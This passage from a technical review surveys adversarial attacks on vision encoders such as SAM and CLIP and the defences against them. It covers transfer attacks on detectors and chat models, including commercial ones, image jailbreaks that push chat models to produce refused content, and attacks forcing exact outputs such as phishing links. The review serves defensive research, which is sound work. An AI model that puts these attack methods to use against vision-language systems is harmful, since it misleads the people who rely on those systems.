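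Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SAM*, aimed directly at resistance. They also devised CPA, the cross-prompt attack in the SAM 3 comparison, and report that it beat earlier attacks on both SAM and SAM 2. Their defence changes only 512 numbers in the model. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a layer's weight matrix as

W = U Σ Vᵀ

Here U and V contain directions, and Σ contains a scale for each direction, called a singular value. Training changes only the scales. If a perturbation acts mainly along a direction with a scale of 3, lowering that scale to 2 reduces the perturbation's effect on the layer's output by a third. Lowering the scale also weakens ordinary information along the same direction, so training has to balance these two effects.

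Long and colleagues report that this raised the mean intersection over union under various attacks by at least 15% while largely preserving SAM's normal performance. Because the change is so small, public SAM remains a close copy of the defended model and still gives the attacker an accurate surrogate. The protection would therefore have to come from damping the perturbation.

For SAM 3, Wang and colleagues tested two defences on images:

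| Defence | No attack | Original UCD pattern | Pattern retrained against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.43 | 18.73 | – |
| Prompt ensembling | 16.55 | 2.03 | – |
| Head fine-tuning | 60.62 | 20.84 | 32.28 |

*Mask AP in %, averaged over five datasets*

Prompt ensembling runs SAM 3 with four wordings of the same phrase, such as "a photo of" the object and "all" of the objects, and keeps candidates with a high enough average score. This defense reduced accuracy on clean images more than the attack reduced the undefended model's accuracy. The gap between clean and attacked accuracy shrank only because accuracy on clean images was already so low.

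Head fine-tuning trains SAM 3's later components on clean and attacked images but freezes the image encoder. It preserved clean accuracy but recovered only about two points under attack, probably because the encoder remained just as vulnerable, as in the Gen-AF tests of last-layer training.

The retrained pattern did less damage than the original, so the adaptive attack was evidently too weak. Because an attacker could keep using the original pattern, 20.84 is the better estimate of how well the defence works.

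On video, the researchers tried temporal filtering, which discards an object's track if its score is low over several frames or its mask changes abruptly. With one altered frame, the filter cut the loss on later frames from 4.00 points to 2.54, but it lowered AP on clean video from 47.45 to 31.44. In all three settings they tested, clean video scored lower with the filter than attacked video did without it.

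Wang and colleagues left out defences that alter the image, saying these can reduce clean accuracy too much. Dithering and blur had lowered DINOv2's clean accuracy by only a few points, so a promising option remains untested. Zhou and colleagues did try image distortions against UAP-SAM2. Spatter and changes in colour saturation didn't help, but they aren't designed to remove fine adversarial patterns. Pruning SAM 2's weights also failed, because it lowered clean accuracy and left accuracy under attack about the same.

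### Whether fine-tuned models inherit the protection

Application developers need to know whether a hardened SAM stays hardened after fine-tuning. Qin and colleagues write that adapted models can inherit SAM's robustness, but they rely on other work for this and did not test any defended model. Long and colleagues present their results as a defence of SAM, and Wang and colleagues tested their defences on SAM 3 itself.

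Of these defences, ASAM comes closest to a test on applications. *Supplementary Material for ASAM* (2024) covers its transfer to two models built on SAM, HQ-SAM and SAM-Adaptor, apparently to check whether the gains in segmentation carry over, since ASAM's stated aim is better segmentation. None of the work on these defences shows that an application fine-tuned from a hardened SAM resists perturbations computed on the public encoder.

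Researchers could start with SAM-Adaptor, because Xia and colleagues attacked shadow and camouflage models of this type. They could train the same adapters on ordinary SAM, ASAM and Robust SAM, then attack each with UMI-GRAT computed on both the ordinary and the hardened encoder. If the hardened versions remained more robust under both attacks, a provider such as Meta could protect many applications by hardening one model. If adaptation removed that advantage, each developer would have to repeat the hardening.

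## CLIP encoders inside detectors and vision-language models

CLIP's image encoder is more widely used than SAM's because systems can compare its features with text. Detectors use it to find objects the user names, and chat models use it to read pictures. Perturbations computed on public CLIP encoders cause errors in many of these systems, including closed commercial ones. But images designed to make one chat model produce forbidden text rarely worked on others.

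### From image features to words

An ordinary detector recognises only the classes in its training data, while an open-vocabulary detector accepts any class name. It encodes the names with CLIP's text encoder, computes features for each region of the image, and labels each region with the name whose features are closest. Some detectors take the region features directly from CLIP's image encoder, while others use their own network, trained to produce features that match CLIP's. Open-vocabulary segmentation labels groups of pixels in the same way.

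Captioners and chat models that accept images pass the features on to a language model. Such a vision-language model has an image encoder f, a connector M that converts the features into a form the language model can read, and the language model L itself. For an image x and a prompt t, the answer is

y = L( M( f(x) ), t )

LLaVA, an open chat model, converts each patch token separately, using one layer in the original version and two in LLaVA 1.5. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) describes two other designs. Flamingo converts the image features with a "perceiver resampler", and BLIP-2 uses a small transformer whose learned query tokens extract information from the features. Both models keep the image encoder frozen.

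### Turning every patch away from its meaning

*As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that one CLIP encoder could be used to break many kinds of application. Its attack, Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM), uses almost the same token-by-token loss as the Downstream Transfer Attack on classifiers, but applies it to all layers at once. The attacker cannot know which part of the image a task will use, so the loss treats each patch separately and the attack disturbs the whole image. The attack ran for 250 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255, randomly resizing the image at each step.

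Hu and colleagues computed perturbations on two CLIP encoders, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a large convolutional network (ConvNeXt-L). They tested the perturbations on 11 segmentation models (some in several sizes), six detectors, three captioners, and two question-answering models.

| Victim and its encoder | Measure | No attack | PRM on ViT-B/16 | PRM on ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
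| SAN, ViT-B | Segmentation score | 54.07 | 6.13 | 30.81 |
| SAN, ViT-L | Segmentation score | 57.70 | 14.37 | 26.18 |
| ZSSeg, ViT-B | Segmentation score | 46.92 | 8.26 | 6.31 |
| FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt-L | Segmentation score | 56.99 | 24.80 | 0.93 |
| CORA, ResNet50 | Detection, familiar classes | 36.81 | 7.13 | 3.39 |
| CORA, ResNet50 | Detection, new classes | 35.49 | 4.47 | 1.35 |
| CapDec, ResNet50×4 | Captions (CIDEr) | 92.4 | 40.6 | 29.7 |
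| LLaVA, ViT-L/14 | Captions (CIDEr) | 106.9 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA, ViT-L/14 | Questions, accuracy | 54.1 | 37.6 | 50.2 |

*Segmentation is the mean intersection over union in %, and detection is the average precision in %.*

Attacks were usually stronger when computed on the victim's own type of encoder, most clearly with FC-CLIP. But a matching encoder was not necessary, and the ConvNeXt perturbations were slightly more effective against ZSSeg than those computed on its own architecture. Encoders with the same architecture but trained only to classify images were much poorer surrogates. CLIP encoders therefore seem to share weaknesses that come from learning to match images with text, whatever their architecture.

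The choice of loss strongly affected how well the attacks worked. Maximising the plain distance between features on ViT-B/16 left the score of SAN's ViT-B version at 34.34, while PRM lowered it to 6.13. An attack on SAN's own training loss lowered SAN's score to 7.12 but left CAT-Seg, another segmentation model, at 38.84, compared with 6.64 under PRM.

The attacks lowered detectors' scores more on classes absent from their training. Under the stronger of the two attacks, detectors kept 29% of their normal score on familiar classes and 14% on new ones. The researchers attribute the difference to detectors relying more on CLIP for classes they were not trained on.

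Question answering held up best, keeping an average of 67% of its normal accuracy. Hu and colleagues suggest that question-answering models often guess from the wording of the question. The attack was probably also weaker because neither of these models used the same encoder as the surrogate. But the mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, because SAN's ViT-L version also had a mismatched encoder and kept only a quarter of its score.

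### One pattern from a large pool of encoders

PRM makes a new perturbation for each image, whereas *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) looks for a single perturbation that works across images, CLIP encoders and tasks. The attacker minimises the cosine similarity between an encoder's features for the original and altered images, averaged over many ImageNet images and several surrogate encoders, with a perturbation budget of 12/255.

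Running dozens of encoders at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer selects a few from a pool of 16, 32 or 64. It gives encoder i the score

Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where Rᵢ is a moving average of the similarity that remains under attack, nᵢ is how often the attacker has chosen this encoder, and n is the total number of choices. The rule comes from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler must divide attempts between machines with unknown payouts. A high Rᵢ means that the pattern does not yet fool the encoder. The second term favours encoders that the attacker has rarely tried.

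Suppose n is 100. An encoder with a remaining similarity of 0.7 that has been chosen 40 times scores 0.7 + 0.48 = 1.18. One with a remaining similarity of 0.2 that has been chosen five times scores 0.2 + 1.36 = 1.56, so the attacker chooses it first. With the pool of 16, the attacker uses the four highest-scoring encoders at each step. Huang and colleagues write that this selection rule is not the main reason the attack works, so the variety of the pool is the likelier cause.

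*DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for both X-Transfer and its own attack, in which a small language model turns a written instruction into a perturbation.

| Universal pattern | Classification by text labels | Finding the text for an image | Finding the image for a text | Captions, COCO | Captions, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Transfer, "vanilla" version | 53.0 | 33.7 | 30.4 | 9.6 | 11.4 |
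| C-PGC, an earlier attack on CLIP | 64.0 | 51.6 | 52.7 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| X-Transfer, pool of 16 | 76.5 | 59.7 | 55.2 | 21.0 | 18.5 |
| DarkLLM | 76.5 | 62.9 | 59.3 | 19.3 | 19.0 |

*Success rate in %. The first three columns are averages over four CLIP encoders that the attacker had not used.*

The pattern is far more effective against CLIP itself than against the captioners, where it succeeded on only about one image in five. Its success also varied within classification, from 49.3% on STL10 to 97.3% on CIFAR100. X-Transfer lowered SAM 2's segmentation score by only 2.2 to 5.1 points on three datasets. The "super transferability" that Huang and colleagues describe therefore applies to models related to CLIP, not to image models in general.

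Sun and colleagues claim that a single perturbation affects SAM 2, CLIP and commercial chat models together. However, their success rates on the chat models are identical to those of their separate targeted attack, so the evidence for a joint effect probably covers only SAM 2 and CLIP. The perturbation lowered SAM 2's score by 19.2 to 30.9 points.

### Attacking the eyes of a chat model

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes a better-informed attacker, who has the victim model's exact image encoder but not its connector or language model. The attack lowers the cosine similarity between the patch tokens of the original and altered images. The paper tested it on two sizes of LLaVA 1.5 and on OpenFlamingo, an open imitation of Flamingo, all of which use CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder. Even with pixel changes limited to 2/255 or 4/255, it reports that captioning performance fell by as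 much as 94.5% and question answering by 75.7%, relative to normal. Pulfer and colleagues had similarly damaged PaliGemma's captions by attacking its encoder, though dithering partly repaired the damage.

Mei and colleagues also tried to prove that damage to the encoder's features must reach the language model. If the connector is a single layer with weight matrix W, then

‖change in the language model's input‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖change in the patch tokens‖

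where σ_min is the smallest singular value of W, the least that the layer can stretch any change. With σ_min = 0.5 and a change of 10 in the tokens, the input to the language model changes by at least 5. The inequality for heads in the toy example put a ceiling on the damage, while this one gives a floor.

The measured losses are stronger evidence than the proof. The proof's floor disappears if σ_min is zero, and it applies to the single-layer connector of the original LLaVA, whereas the researchers attacked LLaVA 1.5, whose nonlinear connector has two layers. A changed input also does not guarantee a wrong answer, since the language model may respond to both inputs in the same way.

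Many chat models use only the patch tokens, so an attack on the class token reaches them indirectly and is weaker. A second result is that, under some simplifying assumptions, the effect of this attack on the connector's output is at most about 3/√n of the effect of attacking the patch tokens directly, where n is the number of patches. For ViT-L/14, n is 256 and the bound is about 0.19.

The attack ran eight times faster than an existing attack on the full model and did not need separate perturbations for each task. Mei and colleagues also report that it transferred to models with other encoders, such as Qwen-VL. Perturbations computed on hardened CLIP encoders transferred more widely than those computed on ordinary ones.

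### When the victim's encoder is unknown

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied why attacks on CLIP often fail against newer chat models, which use many different encoders, often private ones (*Grounding-Driven Attack*). One older attack, computed on CLIP's ViT-L/14, changed 97.0% of the captions from OpenFlamingo, which contains that encoder. Its success rate was 41.8% on LLaVA 1.5, which uses a version of ViT-L/14 for larger images, and only 24.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 24.6% on InternVL3.

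To compare which image patches the models relied on, the researchers took the most important fifth of the patches for each of two models and computed the intersection over union of the two sets. LLaVA and CLIP's ViT-L/14 scored 0.112. Two randomly chosen sets of that size would score about 0.111, because they would share 4% of the image and together cover 36%. By this measure, knowing which patches matter to CLIP does not help an attacker predict which patches LLaVA uses when it generates text.

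Grad-ECLIP computes how much each image patch contributes to CLIP's match between the image and its caption. The resulting text-guided map agreed better with LLaVA, at 0.223. Hiding the patches it marked as important also changed captions more than hiding random ones.

The grounding-driven attack (GDA) uses this map in four steps:

1. Ask a captioning model, such as GPT-4o, to describe the image in a short sentence.
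2. Compute the map M of patches that support the caption.
3. Allow larger changes where M is high and smaller ones elsewhere.
4. Run 100 steps of projected gradient descent to move the image's features away from the caption and from the original image. A third term moves the patches belonging to each noun phrase, such as "a brown dog", away from what they originally represented.

The limit for each pixel in step 3 is

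ε(pixel) = 0.2 · ε + 0.8 · ε · M(pixel) / average of M

so that the average over the image remains ε. With ε = 8, a background pixel where M is zero may change by only 1.6 steps, but a pixel where M is three times the average may change by 20.8. Zhang and colleagues describe the perturbations as bounded by 8/255, which is true only of the average limit. Their attack could make larger local changes than rivals held to 8 steps everywhere.

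| Attack | LLaVA 1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNA with PatchOut | 17.6 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Attack on the whole of BLIP-2 | 28.4 | 26.8 | 23.0 |
| VT-Attack | 46.0 | 31.4 | 31.6 |
| GDA | 55.4 | 39.0 | 41.2 |

*Success rate in % on Flickr30k captions. PNA with PatchOut was made for image classifiers. VT-Attack disrupts patch features, the relations between patches, and overall meaning.*

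A caption has no single correct wording, so a vision-language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. It seems to have counted some captioning errors that the attack did not cause. With PNA and PatchOut, LLaVA's captions matched the original images as well as its normal captions did (average CLIP similarities of 0.3153 and 0.3151), yet the judge recorded a success rate of 17.6%. The average could hide a few damaged captions, but part of every success rate in the table is probably ordinary captioning error. GDA's lead of 8 to 10 points over VT-Attack does not depend on this background rate, although GDA's larger local changes may explain some of the lead.

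### Closed commercial models

To attack commercial models, Zhang and colleagues strengthened every attack by computing it on three CLIP encoders together and randomly transforming the image at each step. GDA then changed the captions of GPT-4o in 80.0% of cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 66.8% and GPT-5.4 in 81.7%, compared with 64.3%, 58.5% and 63.7% for VT-Attack.

They also altered 100 chest X-rays and asked GPT-4.1 to choose one of four diagnoses for each. The paper counts 61% of the altered images as misdiagnosed. It gives no accuracy for the unaltered X-rays, so GPT-4.1 may have made some of those errors without the attack.

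Other attacks are meant to make the model describe a chosen target image instead of the real one. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) used an existing attack of this kind, PRAFAttack, against three recent commercial models. PRAFAttack moves the source image's features towards the target's in five public encoders. Three of these are versions of CLIP, and the others are DINOv2 and the image encoder of a small InternVL3 model.

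SPARK is a generator that supplies the attack's starting perturbation. It has the same purpose as UMI-GRAT's learned start for SAM but makes a new perturbation for each pair of images. The generator applies one small network four times, and each pass corrects the result of the last. With three surrogate encoders, 50 attack steps from this start succeeded 63.4% of the time on six open models, compared with 61.6% for 300 steps from a random start.

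| Attack | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAFAttack, ImageNet pairs | 31.9 | 69.1 | 45.5 |
| With SPARK, ImageNet pairs | 36.8 | 72.1 | 50.7 |
| PRAFAttack, ObjectNet pairs | 16.4 | 45.9 | 28.3 |
| With SPARK, ObjectNet pairs | 17.3 | 49.6 | 36.1 |

*Success rate in % for a chosen target image. Each row uses 1,000 pairs of images.*

The researchers asked the victim model for short captions of the altered image and the target image. A language model, Qwen 3.8, scored the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. Chance matches were rare under this rule, since AnyAttack, a weak attack, succeeded only 0.4% of the time on the open models with ImageNet pairs.

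The changes to the images were fairly large, with a main budget of 16/255. Halving that budget cut PRAFAttack's average success on the open models from 61.6% to 22.5%. Shahgir and colleagues report no results for commercial models at 8/255, but success on them would probably fall sharply too. They also turned reasoning off or set it to low, so the results do not show how the models would perform with more reasoning.

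Sun and colleagues tested targeted attacks on earlier commercial models, also at 16/255. The strongest, M-Attack, matches the features of many crops of the source image to the target. Using several CLIP surrogates, it succeeded on 86% of images with GPT-4o, 63% with GPT-5-mini and 69% with Gemini 3 Flash. The larger version of DarkLLM, which does not optimise a perturbation for each image, reached 67.7%, 58.6% and 60.6% on the same models.

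The tests used different images and victim models, so these higher figures do not show that the newest models are safer. The success criteria may also have differed. Sun and colleagues report a 60% success rate for AnyAttack on GPT-4o, with an average similarity of 0.22. If 60% of the images had scored at least 0.4, the average would have been at least 0.24. So if success meant passing a similarity threshold, that threshold was below 0.4, which is more lenient than SPARK's 0.5.

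No company involved has said that its model contains one of these public encoders. The attacks may instead transfer because separately trained encoders become similar when they learn from similar images and captions. This makes the commercial results weaker evidence for the danger of a shared encoder than the OpenFlamingo results, but it also means that a private encoder gives only partial protection.

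### Why image jailbreaks rarely transfer

A jailbreak is an input that makes a chat model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images on whole vision-language models so that the models would comply with harmful requests. The images worked on the models they were optimised on, but hardly ever on others. Models that shared an image encoder or a language model with the attacked model were not noticeably more vulnerable. The attacks transferred only between nearly identical models, such as two training stages of the same model, and even then only partly.

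This is consistent with the success of attacks through CLIP because the attackers' goals are very different. An attacker who wants only a captioning error can succeed with any of countless wrong captions, whereas a jailbreak must produce a particular kind of answer that the language model has learned to avoid. Making the model describe a target image chosen by the attacker falls between the two. The attacker specifies the content, but the language model only has to describe misleading features as it would any others.

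The loss also differs. A jailbreak's loss is computed on the output words, and its gradient passes back through the language model and the connector, so the optimised image can exploit peculiarities of both. Even if another model has the same encoder and computes exactly the same features, its language model responds to them differently, which would explain why a shared encoder helped so little. An encoder attack doesn't depend on how a particular language model responds, because it removes or replaces the content that any language model would have used.

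Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues developed this idea in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025). They argue that attacks on the input shared by all models can transfer, while attacks applied directly to one model's internal representation usually transfer only if the other model arranges its representation similarly. Suppose model A computes its output as w · h from two internal features h. Model B stores the same features in the opposite order and reverses its weights to match, so both models always give the same output. If w = (1, 0), adding (1, 0) to the internal features raises A's output by 1 but leaves B's unchanged, because B's weights are (0, 1). A change to the pixels would affect both outputs equally.

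Image jailbreaks also change pixels, so the distinction must be in how an attack works, not where the attacker applies it. CLIP encoders all learn to match images with captions, which may make their representations similar enough for feature attacks to transfer. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a perturbation made models for several tasks report a person who was not there, so the error may have had the same meaning across models.

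However, optimising an attack on the encoder's features does not guarantee that it will transfer. With CLIP's ViT-L/14 as the surrogate, M-Attack made GPT-4o describe the target 65% of the time, while AttackVLM, an older feature attack, did so 3% of the time. An attack optimised on a whole model can also transfer when any error counts as success. The attack on BLIP-2 succeeded about as often on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 as the older attack on CLIP did, though both rates were low and included some errors the attacks did not cause. To separate the effects of goal and loss, researchers would need to attack the same models with the same budget, trying both kinds of loss for an arbitrary error, a chosen description and a jailbreak.

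## Replacing CLIP with a hardened encoder

If one laboratory hardens CLIP's image encoder and publishes the weights, developers can swap the new encoder into applications that keep the encoder frozen. This works in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo without retraining any other part. The swap greatly reduces the damage from small adversarial perturbations but does not eliminate it, and it somewhat worsens performance on ordinary images.

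### Training against class names

Ordinary adversarial training ruins CLIP's ability to classify images by text labels, because it breaks the match between image and text features, as *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of defences for CLIP, explains. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed a training loss that preserves this match. Their method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), fine-tunes the image encoder f on attacked images x′. If tₖ is the text feature of class k and y is the correct class, the loss is

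−log [ exp(cos(f(x′), t_y)) / Σ exp(cos(f(x′), tₖ)) ]

The loss is low when the attacked image is closer to the name of its own class than to the names of other classes. Mao and colleagues report that robustness improved by an average of over 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

TeCoA needs a class label for every training image. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP* that its only training text is the names of ImageNet's classes, so the features can become badly distorted relative to any other text. The cosine also ignores the length of the feature vector. The features (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same cosine with every text, but LLaVA's connector would receive numbers twice as large from the second. Retraining the connector could correct the lengths but not the distortion.

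### Keeping the original features

Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither labels nor text. With f₀ for the original CLIP encoder, which stays frozen, and f for the copy in training, the loss for an image x is

L(x) = max ‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖², over all x′ within the budget ε of x

For each image, training proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the original encoder's features f₀(x).
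2. Use ten steps of projected gradient descent to find the x′ whose features f(x′) are furthest from f₀(x).
3. Adjust the weights of f to bring those features closer to f₀(x).

The loss uses the original encoder's output in place of a label, so training can use any collection of images. Since x is one of the permitted choices of x′, the loss is always at least ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖². A low loss therefore means that the new encoder gives nearly the same features as the old one on clean images, so a connector trained on the old features can still work with the new ones.

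Classification by text labels survives for the same reason. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that for any text feature t,

|cos(f(x), t) − cos(f₀(x), t)| ≤ 2 · ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖ / ‖f₀(x)‖

If the original features have a length of 10 and the new ones differ by 0.5, the similarity to any text changes by at most 0.1.

Hardening the encoder shifts its features somewhat. On unaltered ImageNet images, the average squared distance from the original encoder's features was 47.6 for FARE and 292.7 for TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. An attack at 4/255 moved the original encoder's features by 903.8 on the same measure, but FARE's features under attack were only 81.9 from the original encoder's clean features.

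The FARE loss covers only the class token, although LLaVA reads all the tokens from the second-last layer. Schlarmann and colleagues found that including every token in the loss used more memory without improving the results. FARE therefore protects the patch tokens only as a side effect, and confirming that protection requires tests on the complete chat model.

### Results at each training budget

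Schlarmann and colleagues trained CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder with both methods for two passes over ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of either 2/255 or 4/255. They also improved TeCoA's original training settings, which raised its clean ImageNet accuracy on a smaller CLIP encoder from 54.6% to 70.3%, so TeCoA was not a weak baseline. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) later used the same settings for its own TeCoA baseline.

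The attacks used APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. For the chat models, the attacker had full access to the encoder, the connector and the language model.

| Encoder | Classification by text labels | LLaVA 1.5 | OpenFlamingo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 76.2 / 2.3 / 1.0 | 53.0 / 1.0 / 0.4 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0 / 43.6 / 27.0 | 61.6 / 28.3 / 19.0 | 46.4 / 17.9 / 13.3 |
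| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0 / 43.1 / 20.5 | 71.1 / 33.2 / 20.1 | 51.4 / 19.7 / 11.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2 / 42.3 / 31.9 | 55.2 / 33.1 / 24.0 | 41.9 / 16.5 / 13.7 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1 / 45.9 / 32.4 | 65.0 / 36.2 / 26.3 | 47.5 / 18.4 / 14.3 |

*Unaltered images / attack at 2/255 / attack at 4/255. Classification is the average accuracy in % on 13 datasets other than ImageNet. The chat-model scores average two captioning scores and two question-answering accuracies.*

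FARE's main advantage is on clean images, where it beat TeCoA by 5 to 10 points in every comparison. Under attack, the two are much closer. FARE's half-point lead in classification at 4/255 comes from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images on which all the encoders do little better than guessing. Without PCAM, the versions trained at 4/255 average 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA. But on ImageNet, TeCoA, which was trained with that dataset's labels, was clearly more robust, at 44.3% compared with 33.3%.

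Even with the better FARE encoder, LLaVA's average score fell from 65.0 to 26.3 under the stronger attack. The defence did much better when the attacker wanted LLaVA to output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks or a link to a phishing site. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six sentences on 25 photographs each, with 10,000 attack steps. LLaVA output the attacker's sentence every time with the original CLIP, and never with either encoder trained at 4/255. The encoders trained at 2/255 resisted every attack at 2/255, but failed in 2.0% (FARE) and 3.3% (TeCoA) of attempts at 4/255.

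A test with too few attack steps could make even ordinary CLIP look partly robust. With only 500 steps at 2/255, the attack on the undefended model succeeded 59.3% of the time.

### Perturbations made for the old encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested transfer between chat models that shared CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder but had different connectors and language models. Adversarial images computed on OpenFlamingo reduced LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 on unaltered images to 25.5. Those computed on LLaVA reduced OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. When the researchers replaced the target model's encoder with the FARE version trained at 2/255, the same adversarial images scored 115.9 on LLaVA and 78.0 on OpenFlamingo, close to the scores for unaltered images.

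Replacing the encoder makes existing perturbations nearly useless. But the hardened weights are also public, so an attacker who learns of the change can download them. The table's much lower scores against an attacker with the whole model are therefore a safer guide to what attacks can still achieve. Scores against an attacker with the FARE encoder but not the language model would fall between the two.

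### How a new task inherits robustness

The idea that one hardened network can protect later tasks is older than CLIP defences. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained a classifier on CIFAR100, then retrained only its last layer on unattacked CIFAR10 images. The new classifier kept 17.70% accuracy under an attack at 8/255, compared with 0.00% when they started from an ordinary network. Starting from the hardened network also lowered clean accuracy from 83.05% to 72.05%.

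A CIFAR10 classifier built on a robust ImageNet network inherited only part of that network's robustness. Its accuracy was 22.66% under adversarial perturbations of size 5/255, compared with 53.11% for a network adversarially trained on CIFAR10 itself.

Retraining more layers on clean images made the robustness collapse. Shafahi and colleagues therefore added a penalty when fine-tuning the whole network:

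task loss + λ · ‖f(x) − f_robust(x)‖

where f_robust is the encoder before fine-tuning. A larger λ keeps the features closer to the robust ones:

| λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Encoder frozen | 72.05% | 17.70% |

At λ = 0.005, the classifier kept the frozen encoder's robustness and gained 7 points of clean accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues used the penalty to preserve a robust encoder's features while adapting it to clean images. FARE later used a similar penalty to preserve a fragile encoder's clean features while making it robust.

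### A bound for linear heads

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved how much a head can lose when an attack moves the encoder's features. They measure the encoder's weakness by its adversarial sensitivity score,

S = average over n images of max ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, with δ within the budget

For a linear head with weight matrix W, they show that with probability at least 1 − ρ,

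loss under attack − clean loss ≤ C · ‖W‖ · S + B · √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n )

C limits how fast the loss can change with the head's output, and B is the highest value the loss can take. For the usual classification loss, C is 2 and ‖W‖ is the length of the longest row of W. The last term allows for the error in estimating S from a sample of n images, and is unnecessary if the bound only has to hold for those images.

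The bound assumes that the head is a single linear layer, that C and B are finite, and that the n images are independent draws from the distribution the application will face. It holds regardless of how the encoder was trained. A developer can therefore compute S from unlabelled images before choosing a task.

For an encoder hardened on CIFAR100 and a linear head for CIFAR10, S was 0.98 and the longest row of W had length 4.4. This bounds the rise in loss at 2 × 4.4 × 0.98, or about 8.6, far above the actual rise of 0.74. The measured values are also not a strict guarantee, because an attack may not find the largest feature change.

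*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a simplified mathematical model of images. In that setting, ordinary pre-training can leave the downstream model fragile even when it minimizes the pre-training loss. Adversarial pre-training passes robustness on to the downstream model if it makes each unit of the network respond to a single underlying feature.

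Full fine-tuning changes f, so the value of S measured on the published encoder no longer applies. Nern and colleagues compared the two methods:

| Encoder hardened on | New task | Linear head, accuracy | Full fine-tuning, accuracy | S before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | CIFAR10 | 70.9 → 42.2 | 94.2 → 3.9 | 0.98 → 8.93 |
| CIFAR100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0 → 56.2 | 95.1 → 40.0 | 2.11 → 6.68 |
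| CIFAR100 | Intel Image | 78.5 → 56.8 | 90.1 → 7.5 | 1.05 → 6.86 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR10 | 92.4 → 15.8 | 98.6 → 38.4 | 15.7 → 12.6 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2 → 0.0 | 95.7 → 63.5 | 53.2 → 9.0 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2 → 85.3 | 93.9 → 85.8 | 2.7 → 3.8 |

*Accuracy in %, unaltered → attacked images. Fashion-MNIST contains small grey pictures of clothes, and Intel Image contains photographs of scenes.*

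Fine-tuning removed most of the CIFAR100 encoder's robustness on two of the three tasks. The ImageNet encoder was very sensitive to enlarged versions of the small CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST images, and fine-tuning helped on those datasets. A hardened encoder's robustness therefore depends on the kind of image, and a developer can use S to detect this in advance.

This theorem does not cover LLaVA's connector and language model because they are not linear, though they do receive features from a frozen encoder. Developers who have fine-tuned their encoder cannot simply replace it with the public FARE version. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest that such developers apply FARE to their own encoder after training, but did not test this.

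### Hardening from the start

FARE's two passes over ImageNet take about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue that such brief training overfits to ImageNet. They trained a new model, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the start on DataComp-1B, a web collection of images and captions. Its image encoder learned to match each attacked image with its caption, while the text encoder, already trained on clean data, stayed frozen. To save computation, they began with small images and two attack steps. They finished with 336 × 336 pixel images, four steps and perturbations of up to 8/255.

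| Encoder | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Car models | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6 → 0 | 71.7 → 0 | 79.4 → 0 | 61.4 → 0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 74.9 → 42.5 | 39.6 → 13.1 | 37.8 → 8.5 | 22.5 → 6.5 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.8 → 35.4 | 43.9 → 9.7 | 63.8 → 12.7 | 18.2 → 11.1 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 → 60.0 | 63.3 → 42.9 | 91.7 → 88.0 | 37.8 → 5.0 |

*Accuracy in %, unaltered images → images attacked at 4/255 with two APGD attacks of 100 steps each. ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual positions.*

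ΔCLIP reaches 60.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, with clean accuracy less than 2 points below that of OpenAI's CLIP. These results are more trustworthy than those for dithering, because an adversarially trained encoder has no rounding step to block the attacker's gradient. But robustness varies widely between tasks, and on satellite images ΔCLIP was the least robust of the three hardened models.

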